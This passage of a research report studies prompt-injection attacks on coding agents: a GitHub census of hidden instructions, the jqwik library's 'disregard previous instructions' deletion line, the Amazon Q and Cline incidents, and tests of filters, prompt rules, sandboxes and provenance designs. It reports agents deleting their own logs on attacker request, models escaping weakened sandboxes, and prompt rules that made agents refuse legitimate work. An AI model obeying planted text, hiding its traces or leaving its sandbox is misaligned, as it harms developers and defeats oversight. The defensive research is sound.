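The 43 attacks were one in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments in the census. The hypothetical company in the earlier example has 300 agent runs a week that read text an attacker can write, and its agents obey a planted instruction 2% of the time. If each run read one item chosen at random from the census, the company would expect one harmful run in about 10,000 years.

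Attackers target some companies more than others. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including four in the Gemini CLI project. Another eleven were copies of one issue that a single account had filed in its own repositories. Excluding those copies, the six companies received 59% of the attacks.

The attackers had three kinds of goal:

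- Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, usually by getting the agent to print its environment variables or send a token to an outside address.
- Sixteen tried to use the agent for a side job. The eleven copied issues, for instance, told any agent that worked on them to star all of the account's repositories first.
- Eight tried to forge the agent's verdict. One told Microsoft's triage agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that it must let the issue pass.

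The oddest attack targeted a small game for the chat service Discord. The game's owner has a coding agent build features that players request. One player asked for a new command that would also secretly award that player a million points, and suggested ways to hide this from review. A coding agent that treats a user's request as a specification might build it.

More than half of the attacks (24) addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts issues. Nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the project's workflow file before writing the issue.

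Some of these attackers were probably security researchers. Six attacks sent their data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. The typical account was 2.8 years old, which doesn't suggest throwaway accounts. Nakibly and Babo still count such probes as attacks, because these services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell a researcher from a thief. The number of attempted crimes could therefore be well below 43.

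On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still readable in full, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one targeted project had deleted an attack, and the account that filed the copied issues had deleted seven of them. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read the remaining attacks.

### Messages that outsiders can imitate

The largest group of findings, 1,519 in 178 projects, consisted of messages from projects to their own agents. In one project, several agents share a list of issues. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden comment with its name, the time and a random number, waits eight seconds, and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim takes the issue. In another project, a script reads a hidden marker to determine which agent should handle an issue.

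These messages are harmless in themselves, but anyone who can comment on the issue can post an identical one. A stranger could post a false claim to keep other agents away from the issue. Nakibly and Babo also found 47 markers, across 10 projects, that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a skipped check. If the agent or script that reads such a marker doesn't check who posted it, a stranger could approve their own change.

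They didn't examine whether the projects make that check, and they found no attack that copied a marker in real use. The practice is mostly confined to small, experimental projects. The median repository that uses it has one star, and five projects account for 56% of the messages.

It is spreading quickly, however. The figures in this table cover only new issues and pull requests, for which the census is complete:

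| Month in 2026 | New issues and pull requests | Projects' messages to their own agents | Attacks | All findings per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 35 | 15 | 7.0 |
| July | 22.0 million | 84 | 5 | 9.2 |
| August | 24.8 million | 86 | 8 | 14.7 |
| September | 29.4 million | 297 | 4 | 15.4 |

The rate of all findings more than doubled in four months, and the rate of projects' messages to their own agents rose fivefold. The number of projects posting such messages went from 11 to 69, so a few busy projects don't explain the rise. Attacks show no clear trend. June looks worse only because of the eleven copied issues. Without them, the monthly counts are 4, 5, 8 and 4.

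### Replaying the attacks

Finding an attack doesn't show that it worked. In the replay described earlier, Nakibly and Babo had each model act as the kind of agent the attacker targeted. Only gpt-5.6-luna carried out any of the 43 attacks, and it carried out eight (19%). With so few attacks and only one response to each, a model that carried out none could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 8%.

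gpt-5.6-luna was most vulnerable to attacks that tried to forge a verdict. It followed four of the eight, typically by applying the labels the attacker wanted, compared with four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. An agent that sorts issues is supposed to choose labels, so a false instruction about labels is closer to its normal work than a request to send out a token.

Some of the resistance consisted of returning no answer, which left the issue unsorted. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 22 of the 43 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. That result might satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop an agent from doing its job. Malware writers already try this against automated scanners. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian news article, describes files linked to the Shai-Hulud worm with comments that seem to ask for forbidden information. The comments are meant to make an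 AI scanner refuse to continue before it reaches the harmful code.

When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model carried out any attack. That was almost guaranteed, because the census looked only for HTML comments in issues and pull requests, so removing them removed the attack. The result doesn't apply to instructions in visible text. Removing every comment would also delete the messages that projects write for their own agents.

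Khodayari and colleagues found similarly low rates with hidden instructions from the web. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained such instructions. The smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Summarising a page is much safer than running commands, so these rates are a better measure of how persuasive the texts were than of the likely damage.

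### Attacks outside the census

The 43 attacks are a minimum for GitHub. The census would have missed the attack on Claude Code Security Review described earlier, because Guan put the instruction in a pull request's visible title. It also excluded source code, commit messages, and project instruction files, the last of which were the most effective place for an attack in GitInject. Its coverage of comments is thin, since GH Archive held only about 2% of GitHub's new issues by August 2026. The census did not search private repositories or build logs.

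The census could not determine whether any live agent obeyed an attack, but it did observe one following a harmless hidden instruction. The software company Fleet asks any agent that fills in its pull request form to name its tool and model. The agent did so in the one pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined.

### A Java library that addressed coding agents

The clearest known case of build output written for agents began on 25 May 2026, when Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a Java testing library. A developer states a general rule, such as that a discount in the online shop never raises a price, and jqwik tests it on many generated inputs.

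The new version of jqwik printed an extra line whenever the tests ran, with a command to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. A developer watching the tests in a terminal would not have noticed the line, because it appeared in the captured output but not on the screen.

After the instruction, jqwik printed two control codes for the screen, one that erases the current line and one that returns the cursor to its start. A terminal acts on these codes at once, so the instruction disappears before anyone can read it. A CI log or an agent's harness usually just stores the codes with the rest of the output, so the instruction stays in the text, followed by a few stray symbols. *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* quotes the revised user guide, in which Link says he erased the line so as not to disturb human readers.

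Package scanners had nothing obvious to flag. They look for signs such as code that runs during installation, unexpected network connections, file changes and disguised text. This update added only a command to print an ordinary English sentence, which any test library might do. Checking where the package came from would not have helped either, because the real maintainer had released it in the normal way.

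According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), the Java developer Ramon Batllet found it two days later, when he noticed a strange line in his CI logs after an automatic tool had updated jqwik. He decompiled the package into readable code and saw that Link had named the relevant function `printMessageForCodingAgents`.

Accounts differ on how much Link had disclosed. Snyk says the original release notes didn't mention the behaviour. But a reader's comment on OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for “AI” agents* quotes Batllet as saying the notes strongly discouraged using jqwik with coding agents but didn't explain what the library would print. If so, a careful reader of the notes would have known that Link objected to agents, but not that the library would print an instruction for agents to delete files.

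### Whether any agent obeyed jqwik

In the only documented response, Claude Code flagged the instruction the first time it ran the tests, declined to act on it and traced it to the package. Playtech claims that several agents obeyed and deleted important files, and credits its story to The Register, but it doesn't identify any of the agents or projects. The headline of Jacobs's *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* says the trick "almost worked", but the article reports only that Claude ignored it.

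Claude Code's refusal is weak evidence that agents would resist a better attack through a build log. Link's instruction was an open attempt to replace the agent's task and was unrelated to any failing test. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, such attempts failed, but false diagnoses that looked helpful usually worked. A library that printed a plausible but harmful repair step would therefore have been a much harder test.

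An agent that did obey could have deleted work the developer needed, because the instruction covered the developer's own tests as well as the library. Developers can usually restore files they have committed, but may lose whatever they wrote since the last commit.

### Protest or sabotage

Link opposes generative AI on principle. According to Jacobs, Link had argued in earlier writing that its energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and unresolved questions about intellectual property outweigh its benefits. In the discussion on GitHub, Link called the change his "openly communicated resistance". He later told reporters that he was receiving threats and wouldn't comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

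Batllet didn't object to Link's wish to keep agents away, but he said the instruction was as destructive as possible and didn't tell the agent to warn the user first. He argued that the agent has no interests of its own, so the harm falls on the person whose work it deletes. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, called the change "mean" because Link had hidden the message and it also targeted tests written by users.

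OSnews sides with Link and argues that people who let an AI add code they don't understand are to blame for what follows. That argument partly holds for a developer who gives an agent unlimited access and never looks at its work. It is weaker here because Batllet received the change through a routine update, and even someone who watched every test run would not have seen the instruction. Link could have made the same protest with a visible notice.

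He moved partway towards that in version 1.10.1. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* reports that the new message forbids agents to use the library and tells them to ignore all results from its tests. Snyk adds that the message now appears in terminals unless the user turns on a setting to hide it. The new wording doesn't tell agents to delete anything, but an agent that obeyed it might ignore a failing test and report that the code was ready.

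### Amazon Q and Cline

Two other incidents went further than jqwik, because attackers got unauthorised code into coding tools that developers then installed. Both attacks depended on stolen or badly protected credentials. Both also involved text addressed to an agent, though it was used differently in each.

In July 2025, an attacker added code to Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant extension for Visual Studio Code. Amazon said the attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add the code to the extension's public repository, and that version 1.84.0 was then automatically released with the code in it. The code was meant to start an agent on the developer's machine and tell it to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems had changed.

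This attacker used a token to get into the repository and didn't need prompt injection. The instructions for the agent were the last step, and they failed because of a programming mistake, not because a model refused them. They would have reached the agent as its starting request rather than through a file or log, so teaching a model to distrust tool output gives little protection against them.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line coding agent. For about eight hours, developers who installed this version also got OpenClaw, another AI agent they hadn't asked for. The unauthorised version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the harm was far smaller than it would have been with software built to steal passwords.

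Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published a way to obtain Cline's publishing credentials that began with opening an issue. Cline used an agent based on Claude to sort new issues, and text in an issue's title could make that agent run an outsider's code. The attacker could then interfere with the separate job that published releases and steal its tokens. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow after Khan's disclosure but left a working token in place. Khan concluded that someone else had found his earlier tests and used the same method.

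If he is right, the attacker used prompt injection to get into Cline's automated jobs, then used a stolen token to publish the release. The attack didn't depend on any agent following instructions on the machines of developers who installed it. Cline could have prevented the release by revoking the right token, even after the attacker had fooled its agent. Researchers had mostly only demonstrated that a hostile issue could lead to a published package, and this incident is the best evidence so far that it can happen in practice.

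### How incidents come to light

Incident reports probably overrepresent cases in which the agent resisted. When an agent notices a planted instruction, it often tells the user, who may then report it, as happened with jqwik. If the agent obeys, it may say only that it has fixed the problem. Because the agent works under the developer's own account, a deleted file or a message sent to an outside server can look like something the developer did. In the CARI experiment, both Codex and Claude Code deleted the records of their own runs every time they received an instruction to do so from an attacker's service.

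Companies also have reasons not to disclose attacks. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid rewards for reports of the "Comment and Control" attacks but published no advisories. A company that discovers a stolen key may replace it without learning whether an agent, a careless employee or ordinary malware leaked it.

Even a well-documented incident doesn't show how often agents act on the text they read, because nobody knows how many other agents read the same text. Calculating that rate for jqwik would require knowing how many agents ran tests with version 1.10.0 and how many deleted something afterwards. Public repositories hold some of that evidence, since they record committed deletions. Snyk advises developers who ran an agent with that version to look for deletions they can't explain, but nobody appears to have published a search across projects.

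## Tests of the protections

Developers can try to stop an attack by filtering text before the model reads it, training the model to ignore malicious instructions, adding rules to the prompt, or limiting what the agent can do if it follows an attacker's instructions. Researchers have tested filters and prompts far more than limits on the agent's actions.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter is usually a small model trained on examples of prompt injection. It scores incoming text, and the harness can remove or flag anything that scores too high. Shah ran the LogJack texts through three filters and looked at a fourth, from Amazon, that doesn't inspect tool output.

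| Filter | Attacks caught inside logs, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1, plus a false alarm on a harmless control |

Azure caught only a text that announced a "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Yet the filters detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. He concludes that timestamps, error levels and service names make a planted command look like ordinary operations. But he gives no counts for the texts on their own, and the inputs were much shorter without the log, so length may explain part of the difference.

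One possible remedy is a filter that scores each line of a log separately. But if the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless lines, a 300-line build log will produce at least one false alarm about 95% of the time. The agent would lose lines it needs, or the developer would learn to ignore the warnings.

Other protections change the text instead of judging it. Removing HTML comments stopped every attack in the replay of real GitHub attempts, but only because the researchers had searched for attacks in such comments. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses Prompt Shield alongside "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it more easily. The marks can be delimiters or a special encoding. Spotlighting leaves the text readable, which a debugging agent needs, but the protection still depends on how the model responds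 to the text.

### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed set of attacks makes a filter look better than it is, because a real attacker can change the wording until an attack gets through. Researchers imitate this with adaptive attacks, in which a program makes many versions of the attack text, checks how the protection responds to each, and builds on the most successful ones.

Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies of prompt injection and compared the attack success rates reported for six detection systems with the rates under adaptive attack:

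| Protection | Reported attack success | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | under 5% | 93% |
| PromptGuard | under 3% | 91% |
| PIGuard | under 5% | 89% |
| TaskTracker | under 8% | 85% |
| Instruction detection | under 12% | 82% |
| Model Armor | under 10% | 78% |

The review contains no original experiments, and all six of its results for adaptive attacks come from a single study by Nasr and colleagues. Its figures are also inconsistent. The number of defences is 18 in the abstract but 12 in the introduction, and the abstract puts the success rate of adaptive attacks above 85%, although the rate was lower for two of the six systems in the table. I trust the direction of these results more than the exact percentages. Shah cites a separate study in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested.

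LogJack suggests that an attacker may not need to adapt an attack to the protection. Shah's hand-written texts got past Model Armor every time and past ProtectAI's classifier in 31 of 32 cases, slightly more often than the optimised attacks in the review. The texts differ too much for a close comparison, but placing an instruction in an ordinary log seems to hide it about as well as extensive optimisation does.

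Anyone can install the same coding agent that a live project uses and practise attacking it on their own computer. Tenet, for example, had one AI session refine its attack on another. In the live project, a stranger who files hostile issues may get only a few attempts before a maintainer notices.

### Training the model

SecAlign is one method of training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. It teaches the model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted instruction. Maloyan and Namiot report that it reduced attack success from 96% to 2%. As with the filters, new attacks may succeed more often than known ones.

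Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTSYS* that better instruction-following also makes models more susceptible to injection. Results in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, suggest the opposite for its own recent models, at least on the attacks the company tested.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
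| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 | 43.9% |

The first row comes from VentureBeat, the next two from the agency Digital Applied (2026), and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, but the test may have become harder in between.

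The 0.41% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If an attacker succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the model is very hard to fool. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, and each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

The Gray Swan results show that real attempts aren't independent. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attempt, while others are easy. The average would therefore understate the risk for a company whose setup resembles one of the easy scenarios.

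How well a model resists attacks also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all the attacks in the constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

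According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's tests in its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered injection only through connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI used known attacks and reported a single score, with no separate result for coding. VentureBeat's comparison also found no published injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models. The GPT-5.6 figures in the table are more useful, but they were published by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

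Gray Swan, the security company behind the general benchmark, is a partial check on the developers, though it also works with them. Its staff helped write a paper on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The coding results come mostly from Anthropic's own tests.

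### Warnings and prohibitions in the prompt

A developer can't retrain a commercial model but can add rules to its prompt. Fu and colleagues tested two such additions against the ten CARI attacks. The first was a general warning that command output, test failures and tool replies may contain unsafe instructions. The second was a list of forbidden actions, such as reading keys, sending out local information, changing permissions and deleting logs.

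The researchers paired each attack with a legitimate request that arrived through the same failing test, to measure how often the protections also made agents refuse legitimate requests. For example, an agent that refused to install the attacker's package should still have installed an ordinary package that the project needed. Each model received 150 harmful and 150 legitimate requests under each addition.

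| Addition to the prompt | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

In the main experiment, with neither addition, the attacks succeeded 95.8% of the time with Claude and 86.3% with GPT-5.4-mini. The warning therefore made almost no difference for Claude. It seems to have helped GPT-5.4-mini somewhat, but with the warning the model never installed either the attacker's package or the legitimate one, so the warning did not help it tell good packages from bad ones.

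The list stopped far more attacks, but it sometimes blocked legitimate requests while letting similar attacks through. GPT-5.4-mini deleted the records of its own runs in 53.3% of the attacks that asked for this, yet refused every legitimate request to delete stale cache files. It also loosened permissions for the attacker in 60% of runs, but made a legitimate permission change in only 13.3%.

The attack that made the agent rebuild a hundred times was the exception. Under the list, it never succeeded with either model, and both completed the legitimate rebuild every time. A rule against endless repetition can block this attack without blocking the legitimate task, which needs only one rebuild. But reading a login key or installing a package is the same action whether the request is legitimate or malicious, so a rule about the action alone can't distinguish them.

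The results may also overstate how well the list works, because the researchers wrote it knowing which attacks they would test. A company writing its own list would have to guess which attacks to expect. Shah's report-only prompt avoided this problem by forbidding all repairs.

### Limits on what the agent can do

The remaining protections are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. They remove abilities the attacker would need, which also stops the agent from doing some of its ordinary work.

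| Limit | Ability it removes | Work it costs | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the project | Reading or changing files elsewhere on the machine | Jobs that need other projects or the developer's own settings | Damage the project or add a back door to it |
| List of permitted network addresses | Contacting any other address | Installing from new sources, reading documentation, calling live services | Leak data through a permitted site |
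| Short-lived, read-only token | Changing the repository, or using the token later | Pushing fixes, labelling issues, publishing releases | Reveal anything the token can read |
| Human approval of writes | Making a change without asking | Unattended runs, and the developer's time | Disguise a harmful change as routine |

An agent could still repair the online shop's discount function with all four protections in place. It needs to read the source, run a local test and edit one file. It doesn't need cloud keys, or internet access once the packages are installed. A developer can approve the finished change and push it personally. Every protection in the table would cause trouble for an agent that upgrades dependencies and deploys the result.

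Network limits are especially useful against theft because they remove the third condition of Willison's trifecta, a way to send data out. They work only if the permitted sites can't be used to send stolen data. In the "Comment and Control" attacks, the agents leaked keys in GitHub comments, so an allowlist that permitted posting to GitHub would have left that route open.

None of these limits stops the agent from treating a false report as true. Giving agents fewer tools didn't stop the GitInject attacks on their judgment, because a reviewing agent only needs permission to comment to tell a maintainer that vulnerable code is safe.

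### Sandboxes and agents that leave them

The operating system enforces a sandbox whatever the model decides, but a sandbox is still software that people can misconfigure. For example, the attack on the Codex project's release process got past the sandbox of the agent that labelled issues.

An agent may also try to get around the limits without any attacker's help. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials placed outside:

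| Model | Used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, but 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where the sandbox should be stronger and most tasks don't require an escape. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and its sister model than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, so some of the fall in the rate may reflect better recognition of tests.

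Valuable credentials are safer kept off the machine that runs the sandbox, because a key just outside the project folder is safe only while both the sandbox and the agent work as intended.

### What a person should approve

Shah recommends sorting an agent's proposed actions by risk. The harness would allow reading, ask a person before any write, and block shell commands and changes to account permissions. He didn't test this scheme, but he found that checking the agent's commands caught some attacks the input filters missed.

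Blocking the shell would stop a coding agent from running tests. Asking the developer to approve every write would be tiresome, since a bug fix can involve dozens of edits. It would be more workable to let the agent edit freely inside a sandbox and ask only before it installs a new package, contacts a new address, pushes code or publishes a release. The developer would see fewer questions, each about an action that could do damage outside the sandbox. None of the studies discussed here measured how often people would then catch an attack.

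Approval also fails if the agent can turn it off. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot in which text in an issue or a code comment could lead the agent to edit its own settings so that every command ran without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by letting only the user turn on automatic approval. The general remedy is to store an agent's permissions where the agent can't change them.

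### Designs that track where text came from

A stricter approach prevents untrusted text from choosing any of the agent's actions. CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses one model to plan the job from the user's request and call tools, and a second model, without access to tools, to read untrusted text. A conventional program passes information between them and checks each action against a policy.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email this month's invoice total to the accountant. Before any model reads the invoice, the first model writes a plan to find it, extract the total, and send that number to the accountant. A malicious invoice can still supply a false total, but it can't add a second recipient because the plan has no such step.

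According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo. The figure measures how much useful work the design can do with its guarantee in place, so it doesn't mean that 23% of attacks succeed.

Microsoft's FIDES uses a related principle, information-flow control. It labels data by source and keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data. A fixed rule can then forbid, for example, any command that depends on text from a public issue. Because the rule checks the label rather than the words, more persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker.

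Debugging fits such designs badly. Take the request to fix the failing discount test:

1. The planning model can decide in advance to run the tests. This step needs no untrusted text.
2. The log names the file with the fault. The second model can extract the name, and a policy can allow the agent to open any file inside the project.
3. The repair depends on what the log and the file contain. If the planning model reads them, a stranger's words can influence it. If the second model writes the repair, untrusted output becomes part of the program.
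4. The agent runs the tests again and so executes that code. Under a strict rule, everything the code prints is now untrusted too.

The problem is worse if the second log reports something unexpected, such as a missing package, because the original plan has no step for installing one. The agent can stop and ask, which takes time, or add a step based on the log, which gives the attacker back the influence that the design was meant to remove. A plan could include "install any missing package" from the start, but then the log's contents would determine which package the agent installs. A policy that permits only packages on the project's approved list would prevent an attacker from exploiting this, but the agent would have to ask whenever the project needs a new one.

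Wen and colleagues similarly criticize fixed plans in general for gaining security by restricting an agent's ability to adapt. Their design, AgentSys, lets the agent change its plan. A separate worker agent reads each tool's output and returns only a few values in a format chosen beforehand, so the main agent never sees the rest. For the discount test, the values could be the file, line, expected price and actual price.

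On AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced attack success to 0.78%, and agents completed slightly more tasks than without protection (64.4% compared with 63.5%). Isolating the workers, without its other checks, reduced attack success to 2.19%.

Part of the benefit may come from removing hostile text early. In an ordinary agent, the text stays in the context and the model reads it again at every later step. Wen and colleagues found that attacks on unprotected agents in four-step tasks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the text arrived in the first step, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. Coding agents often take dozens of steps, so they could benefit more from early removal.

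These results may not carry over fully, however. In the GitInject tests, AgentDojo missed most of the attack routes that worked on GitHub. Also, a price fits into a fixed format, but many faults need an explanation in words. If the format includes a field for the likely cause, an attacker can put a false diagnosis there, which is what fooled the agents in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments.

Fu and colleagues suggest building their distinction between diagnostic and action authority into the system, which would track which component sent a reply and block sensitive actions beyond that component's authority. They haven't built or tested such a system, and someone would have to define the authority of every service.

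### Whether the remaining risk is manageable

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says prompt injection may never be fully removed. OpenAI acknowledged much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees that it is impossible to prevent in the general case, but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

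Combining protections can make successful attacks rare, even if each protection occasionally fails. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, makes the optimistic claim that a well-trained model, injection detectors and Claude Code's auto mode together reduce attack success to "~0". Cherny created Claude Code, so he isn't a neutral judge.

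The hypothetical company from earlier could expect about three harmful runs a year if its agents obeyed a planted instruction 2% of the time. If a better model obeyed only 0.2% of the time, and limits on the agents' permissions prevented harm in nine out of ten of those cases, the company would expect about one harmful run every 32 years.

That calculation assumes that the permissions work equally well against every attack. They may work worst against the attacks most likely to fool the model, because an attack that resembles an ordinary repair also relies on ordinary actions, which the permissions are more likely to allow. If the permissions stop only half of the attacks that get past the model, the company should expect a harmful run about every six years. An attacker who keeps rewording the text would shorten that interval further.

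The severity of the harm matters as much as its frequency. A company might accept a spoiled test run every six years, but not the theft of a key that lets a stranger publish software to thousands of users. Permissions can prevent a particular agent from giving away that key by denying it both the key and any way to reach the job that holds it. This works even if nobody knows how often the model obeys instructions in build logs and files.

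Stronger models also protect only the projects that use them. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 Luna than against Claude Opus 5. A project that chooses Luna for its speed has to rely much more on limiting its agent's permissions.
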